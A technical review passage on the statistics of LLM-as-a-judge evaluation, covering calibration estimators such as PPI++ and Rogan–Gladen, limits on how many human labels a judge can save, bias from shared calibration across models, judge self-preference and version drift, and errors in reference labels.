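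Intervals built from the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of the 50 repetitions. The raw scores had a typical error of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the intervals allowed only for sampling error, which was far smaller. Calibration cut the typical error to 0.023. But if an analyst then treats the fitted curve as exact, the intervals are still much too narrow, as these coverage figures for nominal 95% intervals show.

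| Prompts | Share labelled | Curve treated as exact | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 21% | 85% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

The jackknife divides the labelled outputs into groups and refits the curve with each group left out. It estimates the calibration variance from how much the final score changes, then adds this to the sampling variance. The bootstrap refits the curve on 2,000 redraws of the prompts. It also adds the mean remaining error on the labelled outputs, the same kind of correction as in the EIF estimator, which removes a bias that the jackknife does not.

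With 5% of the data labelled, calibration accounts for "over 50%" of the total variance according to one passage in the paper, and about 90% according to its plot of results for 1,000 prompts. Either share is large enough to explain why the intervals in the third column fail. Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, the experiment tests the statistics but not whether the calibrated scores match human opinion. Human labels would probably be noisier, so labelling 5% might not be enough.

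The calibration curve also needs to fit the model being scored. The paper recommends labelling about 50 to 200 outputs from each new model and testing whether the mean error left after calibration is zero. The curve learned on the base model passed this test for three of the other configurations, but for the unhelpful one the calibrated score was 0.31 too high.

In a separate experiment on human preferences, the paper varied the share of "correct" labels in the calibration sample while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. The calibrated score was 14 points too low when the calibration share was 30% and 14 points too high when it was 70%. Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below one point. The calibration curve gives the probability that an output is correct at a given judge score, which rises when more of the outputs are correct overall. Rogan–Gladen uses sensitivity and specificity, which need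 not change with that share.

This matters for a trend because the share of correct outputs changes. Fiedler notes that PPI++ generally needs labelled outputs from each evaluated model, whereas Rogan–Gladen can reuse one set of error rates if they are stable. For thirty models with 200 labels each, PPI++ would need 6,000 labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

When judge verdicts far outnumber human labels, PPI++ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ² compared with direct human scoring, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. It therefore needs that same fraction fewer labels for equal precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the problem as two-stage sampling, with cheap ratings for every output and expensive ones for a subset, and gives formulas for planning both sample sizes.

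For the gap between two models, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their judge scores and the difference in their labels on the same inputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this result and applies it to machine translation. If the squared correlation is 0.4, an evaluator needs about 40% fewer labelled inputs to compare two systems with the same precision. If a judge's verdicts mostly reflect which inputs are hard, it could be useful for scoring each model but nearly useless for separating two close ones.

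Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove two results about these savings. First, if verdicts are binary and the labels are a uniform random sample, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI++. With the judge, n labels then give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. Second, ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. Together, these results imply that such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs it grades.

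Dorner and colleagues prove the limit on ρ² by maximising it over all the allowed error rates, but there is also a shorter argument. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels on a share θ of the outputs. If it starts to reject some, each incorrect output it rejects adds an agreement and each correct one removes an agreement. If the final agreement is no higher than θ, the rejections have removed at least as many agreements as they added, so at least half of the rejected outputs must be correct.

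Let μ be the share of correct outputs among those with a given verdict. For rejected outputs, μ is at least one half, as just shown. The same holds for accepted outputs, since otherwise overall agreement would be below 50%. The variance of the labels within each group, μ(1 − μ), is therefore at least (1 − μ)/2. Averaged over both groups, the variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is at least (1 − θ)/2. Since the labels' total variance is θ(1 − θ), the unexplained fraction is at least 1/(2θ). Each label combined with the verdicts is therefore worth at most 2θ labels used alone, which is never more than two.

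If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones, the judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time. But the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels, ρ², is only 0.44, so each label combined with the judge's scores is worth 1.8 labels used alone.

According to Lee and colleagues' condition in the previous section, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats direct human scoring only if ρ² is at least one half. Because of the limit above, the correction therefore never has an advantage over the same number of randomly sampled human labels on the same model when the judge meets Dorner and colleagues' condition.

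### Why the limit matters for the newest models

A newly released model is often better than the model that judges it. When judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, such a judge will agree with the labels less often than the new model answers correctly. In two-way classification, for example, the judge's rate of agreement with the labels equals its own accuracy on the task.

The theorem's condition depends on the model's score, not on how new the model is. A frontier model that scores 30% on a hard benchmark may fall outside it, because a judge with a good answer key could easily agree with the labels 90% of the time. Even when the condition doesn't hold, a judge may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The judge with a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90 agrees with the labels 86% of the time on a model that scores 57.1%, but adding its scores only helps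 as much as doubling the number of labels. For a model that scores 95%, adding them is equivalent to having 1.25 times as many labels.

The same argument works with "correct" and "incorrect" exchanged, so the judge also saves few labels for very weak models. At a true score of 5%, each label combined with this judge's scores is worth 1.15 labels alone. The judge would therefore help least at the two ends of a trend that runs from near-total failure to near-total success, and those ends have the most influence on the slope.

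Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the answer key for other models. The value of a label stayed below two except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, it stayed below two for all six models. In the earlier studies they survey, the gain was rarely more than 50%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured values may not hold for current judges, but the proof does not depend on the models.

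Suppose, as an extreme case, that a two-choice test uses an outdated judge's answers as the key, and the evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge would mark those extra correct answers wrong, so raw scores would fall as models improved. With debiasing, each label would count as at most 1.125 labels.

### Ways around the limit

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can further reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε (epsilon) as many mistakes as the model, PPI++ can make each label worth up to 2/ε labels used alone. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes, the limit is four. Judges could be this accurate on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader.

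Continuous scores help somewhat. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's answers on MMLU with the probabilities it gave to each option, savings rose for every evaluated model. They stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a version of the theorem for continuous scores explains why. Using several judges may also work better than using one. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes MultiPPI, which divides a budget between expensive measurements and several cheaper, correlated raters.

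The theorem also assumes that the outputs people label are chosen uniformly at random, and relaxing this assumption can make a large difference. In the example with 90 correct answers, all the wrong answers are among the 20 the judge rejects. An evaluator who knew this could label only answers from that group, and each label would be as informative as nine random ones. But checking whether the judge ever accepts a wrong answer requires labels from the accepted group. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for choosing which items to send to the expensive rater. It finds that the benefit depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how unevenly they are spread, and how much the expensive ratings vary.

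Liu and colleagues tested such designs on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with labels for a quarter of each pool. They divided the outputs into ten bins by judge score, labelled the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. Adding the best fixed PPI-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0–5.3%, because sorting the outputs into bins had already captured most of what the judge's scores could contribute.

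Labelling some bins more heavily than others brought larger gains in some pools but increased the error when the judge was confident about outputs on which human verdicts varied. For the question-answering systems, Liu and colleagues used a pilot round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. A cautious version of this method gave lower error than allocation by judge scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But the ordinary 95% intervals were then too narrow, covering the true score only 88–94% of the time.

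## When one calibration serves many models

With shared calibration, evaluators use one set of judge error rates for all models, so they don't have to label every model's outputs. Fiedler studies how this affects the estimated difference between two models, which matters for trends because their slope depends on such differences.

### The gap between two models

Suppose a judge accepts 50% of an older model's outputs and 60% of a newer model's, and the evaluators use a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. The corrected scores are (0.50 − 0.20)/0.70 = 42.9% and (0.60 − 0.20)/0.70 = 57.1%, a gain of 14.3 points. Both formulas subtract the same false-positive rate, so it cancels from the difference:

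gain = (newer raw score − older raw score) / J

An error in J does not cancel. If the judge really accepts 30% of incorrect outputs from both models, J is 0.60 and the corrected scores are 33.3% and 50%. The scores fall by 9.5 and 7.1 points, but the gain rises only from 14.3 to 16.7 points.

Fiedler derives the variance of the gain with the delta method:

V/(N·J²) + (raw gap)²·[q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J⁴

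Here N is the number of questions and V is the variance across questions of the difference between the two verdicts. V is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. The other term is the calibration uncertainty. With 100 labels of each type, it contributes a standard error of 1.0 point to the gain, compared with 3.7 and 3.5 points for the two individual scores.

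This kind of calibration error multiplies every gap in the trend by the same factor. As J rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the range of its 95% interval, the gain falls from about 16.6 points to 12.5 but stays positive. If a judge's error rates were the same for all models, shared calibration would work better for trends than for single scores.

### When the error rates differ

Now suppose the judge's false-positive rate on the newer model differs from the shared estimate of 0.20, while the raw scores, the sensitivity and the older model's score stay the same.

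| False-positive rate on the newer model | Its true score | Real gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62.5% | +19.6 |
| 0.20 | 57.1% | +14.3 |
| 0.30 | 50.0% | +7.1 |
| 0.375 | 42.9% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 40.0% | −2.9 |

An analyst who uses the same calibration for both models reports a gain of 14.3 points in every row. At a false-positive rate of 0.30 the real gain is half that, and at 0.40 the newer model is worse than the older one. Neither more grading nor more labels on the older model corrects this error.

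Fiedler gives a formula for the error. Let Δq0 and Δq1 be the judge's specificity and sensitivity on the unlabelled model minus those on the labelled one. For large samples, the unlabelled model's corrected score is off by:

[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J

where θ is that model's true score and J comes from the labelled model. For the row with a false-positive rate of 0.30, this is 0.50 × 0.10/0.70, or 7.1 points. As in the variance formula, specificity matters most for weak models and sensitivity for strong ones.

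If the judge gets better or worse at recognising both correct and incorrect outputs, the two terms partly cancel. If it becomes more lenient, they add up, because sensitivity rises while specificity falls. When sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by five, J stays the same, but the raw score rises by five points and the corrected score by 7.1, whatever the model's ability.

Switching to another estimator does not remove the division by J. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from a different model, PPI++ is unbiased only if its weight λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

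### Fiedler's simulations and real comparisons

Fiedler simulated two models whose true scores differ by five points, with a judge that distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs more reliably for the better model. In one set of runs, J differed by 0.05 between the models. Intervals from shared calibration had coverage below 95% even at moderate J, and coverage worsened as J fell. In another set, J was 0.30 for the weaker model and the difference grew from 0 to 0.30. By the end of that range, shared calibration had larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores.

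PPI++ with labels from each model performed much better in both sets. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels avoided most of the bias but had high variance. The conditions were fairly mild for shared calibration because the simulated judge's sensitivity and specificity rose together, so their effects partly cancelled.

The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions in four subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared version took the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Gemma 3 12B were a new model whose answers nobody had labelled.

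The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in points, and ΔJ, which is J for Gemma minus J for Qwen. Brackets show 95% intervals. The estimates in the PPI++ column use the same total number of labels as shared calibration, but split between the two models.

| Subject and judge | ΔJ | True gap | Raw gap | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 |
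| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | +1.0 |
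| Engineering, Mistral | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +5.5 |

Gemma and Qwen were almost level in mathematics, but shared calibration put Gemma clearly behind with both judges. The Mistral judge's sensitivity and specificity were each six points lower for Gemma than for Qwen. According to the bias formula, this makes Gemma's corrected score 5.4 points too low. The actual error was 7.3 points, and Fiedler attributes the difference to sampling noise in the calibration set.

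The results for biology were much worse. With Mistral as the judge, shared calibration estimated Gemma's score at 24%, when the true score was 77%. Separate calibration with the Rogan–Gladen formula gave an interval for the gap from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimates were nine or ten points too high.

Fiedler attributes this to the poor quality of the judges, since J for Gemma was only 0.09 and 0.18. The way the questions were split may also have contributed. Qwen's corrected score with Mistral was 58% against a true 72%, even though the error rates came from Qwen's own labelled answers. An unrepresentative set of calibration questions would explain that gap. It would also make PPI++ inaccurate, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels when J is near zero.

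Some raw gaps in the table are nearly exact only because the judge's errors happened to cancel. In law, Mistral overrated both models by similar amounts, and in engineering, Gemma 4 underrated both. Across all eight comparisons, the raw intervals and the intervals from shared calibration each missed the true gap six times, while the PPI++ intervals missed it once.

### Checking ΔJ

Fiedler proposes ΔJ as a diagnostic. If its interval excludes zero, sharing the calibration is hard to defend. An interval that includes zero is necessary for sharing but not sufficient. In the table, the interval included zero in six comparisons, and shared calibration still missed the true gap in four of them.

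ΔJ can hide a change in leniency. In engineering, Mistral's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma and its sensitivity about five points higher. These differences partly offset each other in ΔJ, whose interval included zero, but their effects on the corrected gap added up. The interval for the difference in specificity alone excluded zero, so it is worth comparing the two error rates separately as well.

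Small samples can also hide differences in the judge's error rates between models. With 100 labels of each type for each model, and the error rates of the worked example, the interval for ΔJ is about ±0.14. A ten-point rise in the false-positive rate, enough to halve the gain, could easily go unnoticed. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 770 labels of each type per model.

The check also requires labels from every model in the comparison, so sharing the calibration saves less labeling. Fiedler suggests first establishing stability for a judge and a set of models, then sharing the calibration in later evaluations.

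Fiedler asks authors to state in published results whether scores are raw or corrected, which estimator they used, how many calibration labels they had and whether models shared them. Authors should also say which sources of uncertainty their intervals cover, such as calibration sampling, test sampling or repeated judge runs. They should report sensitivity, specificity and J, plus ΔJ for comparisons, all with intervals. When these diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

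### What has to stay constant

Calibration can transfer from one model to another even if their abilities differ, provided the right quantity stays the same. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators on this point. In their simulation, half of the graded outputs were correct, while the share of correct outputs in the calibration sample ranged from 25% to 75%. The judge's error rates were the same in both. For a calibration share of 75%, and the judge with specificity 0.70 and sensitivity 0.90 from their other simulations, the formulas give these errors:

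| Estimator | What must match between the two sets | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, as it uses no calibration | +10 |
| Labels only | The share of correct outputs | +25 |
| Plain PPI | The judge's mean error | +10 |
| Share correct for each verdict | That share | +16 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0 |

The share of correct outputs changes along a trend, so the three estimators in the middle of the table cannot use labels from an older model. Only Rogan–Gladen can, and it requires what *Causal Judge Evaluation* calls confusion-matrix stability.

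Lee and colleagues justify the requirement by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. This is weaker support than it seems, because a false-positive rate is an average over a model's incorrect outputs and can change even when the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of obviously wrong answers and 50% of plausible ones. If a quarter of the older model's wrong answers are plausible, its false-positive rate is 20%. If three quarters of the newer model's are plausible, its rate is 40%, which reverses the sign of the gain in the worked example.

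Lee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in length, style or prompt type can break the assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and combining the results. This works if the groups account for whatever changed and each group has enough labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* names error rates that vary with the input or its difficulty as a key problem for future work.

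### Answers that are harder to judge

Judges are much less reliable on close cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right on 98% of the benchmark's cases with near agreement and 62% of its ambiguous ones. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), thirteen models' scores for inconsistent judgements were about 200% higher on a hard set than on an easy one, where answers differed clearly in quality. If newer models produce more hard cases, which neither result shows, a judge's error rates will rise from older models to newer ones.

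In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well judges trained on older models' answers assess those of newer models. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, mostly newer or larger, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They trained three judge models on the weak group's answers with each of three methods, producing nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the strong group's answers.

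Retraining judges on the strong group's answers improved their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the retrained judges did worse on the weak group's answers than on the strong group's, so difficulty can't fully explain the results. Judges seem to do best on the kind of answer they were trained on. The experiment covers fine-tuned judges that compare pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how much the sensitivity and specificity of a general-purpose judge would change.

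### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also have different error rates for models from its own developer. High ratings alone don't prove this, since those models may give better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to distinguish judge error from real differences in answer quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used this approach in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models answered programming problems from LiveCodeBench and then judged whether each solution passed each of 5,685 tests. Running the tests gave the correct verdicts. The researchers divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

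The ratio was clearly above 1 for most judges. It was about 1.7 or 1.8 for the two Claude models, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and its ratio is probably so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. A model that overlooks a bug when writing a program may well overlook it again when judging. Pombal and colleagues found similar results when judges assessed other models from their own family.

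On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. The reference for that comparison was a majority vote of five models, not human labels. On an instruction-following test, voting by several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also looked at medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes the judge's own answers, so it can't separate a judge's preference for its family's answers from a preference for its own. Removing the scoring rubric barely changed self-preference.

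Judges don't always favor models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found positive self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and negative self-bias in Llama 3 8B. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 4 accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98% of Qwen's. An analyst therefore can't apply one standard correction for family bias. When one company's model judges a trend, that company's releases need their own labels, and the error in the slope will be largest if those releases cluster at one end of the trend.

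### A new version of the judge

Developers update and withdraw models, so a trend that runs for years will probably outlast its judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score the same set of research proposals. They measured the changes in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.33 SD.
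- GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 SD.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one.
- Gemma 4 was 0.11 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on average, a difference that could be chance.

The Gemma average hides opposite shifts for weak and strong proposals. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. If the same happened with AI models of rising ability, regrading them all with the new judge would make the trend steeper, and no single adjustment for leniency would undo that.

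Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no dependable improvement between successive releases of MiniMax judges on four data sets. The largest Qwen3 judge was more accurate than the smallest on one data set (68% compared with 46%), but both scored 77–78% on another.

A change in the judge is still the easiest kind of drift to handle, because evaluators can run the new version on outputs that people have already labelled and re-estimate its error rates without new labelling. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples to check whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, their order has changed, or only their general level has moved. They recommend recalibrating only if the general level alone has moved. If the order has changed, they advise rescoring everything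 or keeping the old judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a similar set for continuous monitoring. The current judge regularly rescores fixed, human-labelled items called anchors. Since neither the items nor their labels change, any shift in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

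Anchors can miss errors that affect trend estimates, though. Because they contain old answers, they can't show whether a judge makes more mistakes on a new model's answers or favours models from its own family. Detecting these errors requires labels on the new answers.

### Bounding the error rates

If nobody can label the new model's outputs, an analyst can state how far the judge's error rates on them might plausibly differ from those on the old model's outputs, and report the resulting range of estimates. Fiedler's data offer a rough guide to the size of that difference. Across the eight comparisons, estimated specificity differed between the two models by 1 to 16 points and sensitivity by 2 to 24, with both medians between five and six points. Some of this variation is sampling noise.

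In the worked example, take the older model's score of 42.9% as settled and let both error rates for the newer model vary.

| Allowed change in each rate | Newer model's score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 14.3 |
| 5 points either way | 50.0% to 64.3% | 7.1 to 21.4 |
| 10 points either way | 42.9% to 71.4% | 0 to 28.6 |

The ranges leave out sampling error and give the worst combination of rates the same weight as any other. Even so, the ten-point limit is not especially cautious, because two of Fiedler's eight comparisons exceeded it for specificity and two exceeded it for sensitivity.

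When a few labels are available for the new model, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) combines them with such bounds. Its constrained maximum-likelihood method finds the true score, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only error rates inside the bounds. This stops a handful of unusual labels from pulling the estimates to implausible values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group reduced it by up to about 30%.

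Wrong bounds introduce a bias that more data can't remove. The paper analyses the simplest case, in which the analyst fixes each error rate at a single value. In a small sample, slightly wrong values can still give a more accurate estimate than leaving the error rates unconstrained, because the estimate varies less. As the sample grows, that advantage shrinks while the bias remains, so the unconstrained estimate eventually becomes more accurate.

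The paper's bounds are 75% credible intervals computed from labels on the model being evaluated. Bounds could also come from outside sources, such as labels on earlier models, but the paper's experiments do not test this. The paper leaves the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

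## Errors the calibration sample does not show

A calibration sample shows how often a judge's verdicts differ from the reference labels, but not how often the labels themselves are wrong. It also covers the judge under only one prompt and one set of settings. Standard calibration intervals leave out both sources of error, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove them.

### Reference labels with errors

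Human graders reject some good answers and miss some mistakes, so they have their own sensitivity, h1, and specificity, h0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share θ of outputs is correct, people are expected to accept a share h1·θ + (1 − h0)(1 − θ). This has the same form as the equation for a judge's raw score, so an analyst who knew h1 and h0 could correct the human score with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

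Errors in the labels also distort the judge's estimated error rates. The usual estimate of sensitivity is the share of human-accepted outputs that the judge also accepts. As Choi and colleagues point out, this measures agreement with the annotator rather than correctness.

Suppose a person and an LLM judge grade the same 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct. The person has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so the judge is no more likely to be wrong on a correct output that the person got wrong, and the same holds for incorrect outputs. Both then accept 600 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 513 correct outputs and 400 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 8 incorrect ones, 521 in total. The counts for the other combinations of grades are calculated in the same way.

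| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 521 | 89 | 610 |
| Person rejects | 99 | 291 | 390 |

The judge's apparent sensitivity is 521/610, or 0.85, and its apparent specificity is 291/390, or 0.75. Its apparent J is 0.60, although its real J is 0.70.

The apparent rates also depend on the share of correct outputs, so using one calibration for several models introduces errors. Suppose the true score rises from 30% for an older model to 90% for a newer one. The judge's raw scores are 41% and 83%, and correcting them with the apparent rates above gives 26% and 96%. The estimated gain is therefore 70 points, when the true gain is 60. Labelling each model's outputs separately avoids this error, but the corrected scores then match the person's scores of 35.5% and 86.5%, a gain of only 51 points.

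If h1 and h0 are known, Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's real error rates. Let a be the share of all outputs that are correct and accepted by the judge, and b the share that are incorrect and accepted by the judge. Under independence:

share both accept = h1·a + (1 − h0)·b

share only the judge accepts = (1 − h1)·a + h0·b

Solving these two equations gives a and b. In the example, 0.521 = 0.95a + 0.10b and 0.099 = 0.05a + 0.90b, so a is 0.54 and b is 0.08. The corrected human score is (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.60. Dividing a by 0.60 gives the judge's real sensitivity of 0.90, and dividing b by 0.40 gives its real false-positive rate of 0.20.

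The analyst has to learn h1 and h0 from another source, because the table contains only three independent numbers and there are five unknowns: θ and the two error rates of each grader. Choi and colleagues conclude that one noisy label per output is generally not enough to determine the true score. Evaluators need repeated labels, or a subset on which experts have settled the right answer. If that subset has 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, the error in estimating h1 and h0 alone gives the corrected human score of 60% an uncertainty of about ±6 points, however many ordinary labels people collect.

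### Mistakes that people and judges share

The matrix correction fails when the human annotator and the LLM judge make mistakes on the same outputs. For example, a tired annotator and a language model might both miss a hidden error in a fluent answer.

Suppose the error rates are the same as in the example, but the judge accepts all 40 incorrect outputs that the person accepts, plus 40 others, and rejects all 30 correct outputs that the person rejects, plus 30 others. The last two rows of the table show the estimated gain when the true score rises by 60 points, from 30% to 90%.

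| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on which the graders agree | 812 | 930 |
| Apparent sensitivity and specificity | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.95 and 0.90 |
| The same after the matrix correction | 0.90 and 0.80 | 1.02 and 0.97 |
| Estimated gain, apparent rates | 70 points | 50 points |
| Estimated gain, after the matrix correction | 60 points | 42 points |

With shared errors, the judge agrees with the labels on 93% of outputs although only 86% of its verdicts are right. The matrix correction overstates the judge's accuracy even more, because it assumes independent errors, and under that assumption only an almost perfect judge could agree with the labeler so often. Here it gives a sensitivity of 1.02, which an analyst would recognize as impossible, but a smaller overlap in errors could give plausible values that are still wrong. The correction uses all three numbers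 in the table, so none are left to test whether the errors are independent.

Label errors can therefore make a trend look too steep or too shallow, depending on whether the judge makes the same errors. Measuring how often it does would require outputs with a known right answer, a human label and a judge verdict.

Overlapping errors are a particular concern when another language model supplies the reference labels, as GPT-5 did in the main experiment of *Causal Judge Evaluation*. *JABER* (2026) notes that judges with similar training data or prompts tend to make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap for nine judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one.

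The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. A reference label chosen by majority vote of such a panel therefore rests on much less evidence than nine independent opinions would provide, even though it may look well checked.

### When no single label is right

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and factuality, where several answers are defensible depending on how the rater reads the instructions. Such cases have no hidden correct label for a matrix to recover.

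*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of disagreement occurs in three software benchmarks. In one, six people rated commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to code changes) from 0 to 4 on how well they described the change and how well they explained the reason for it. All six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of messages for the description and 21% for the reason. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

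Researchers often treat the median of such ratings as the truth. A median varies less than one person's ratings, so a judge may seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies all fell below this human baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement.

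The rule for combining ratings can also change the size of a trend. Suppose 45% of raters would accept any given output from an older model, and 55% would accept any given output from a newer one.

| Reference label | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| Majority of three | 43% | 57% | 15 |
| Majority of nine | 38% | 62% | 24 |

Each of the three gains is correct under its own definition of the score. The panel size and voting rule are part of that definition, so they need to stay the same across the whole trend.

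More labels reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates disagreement among experts from uncertainty due to the judge's limited information about their views. In one test, a judge predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions, with the rolls standing in for expert labels. As the number of revealed rolls grew from zero to ten per die, the estimated uncertainty due to limited information fell from 0.190 to 0.052 on an entropy scale, while the estimate of disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to its true value of 0.89.

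Lail then used the method to decide which of 3,113 sentence pairs to send for more labels. Choosing pairs by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

A bigger problem arises when two groups of raters measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a data set in which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries from 16 systems. On four aspects of quality, one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

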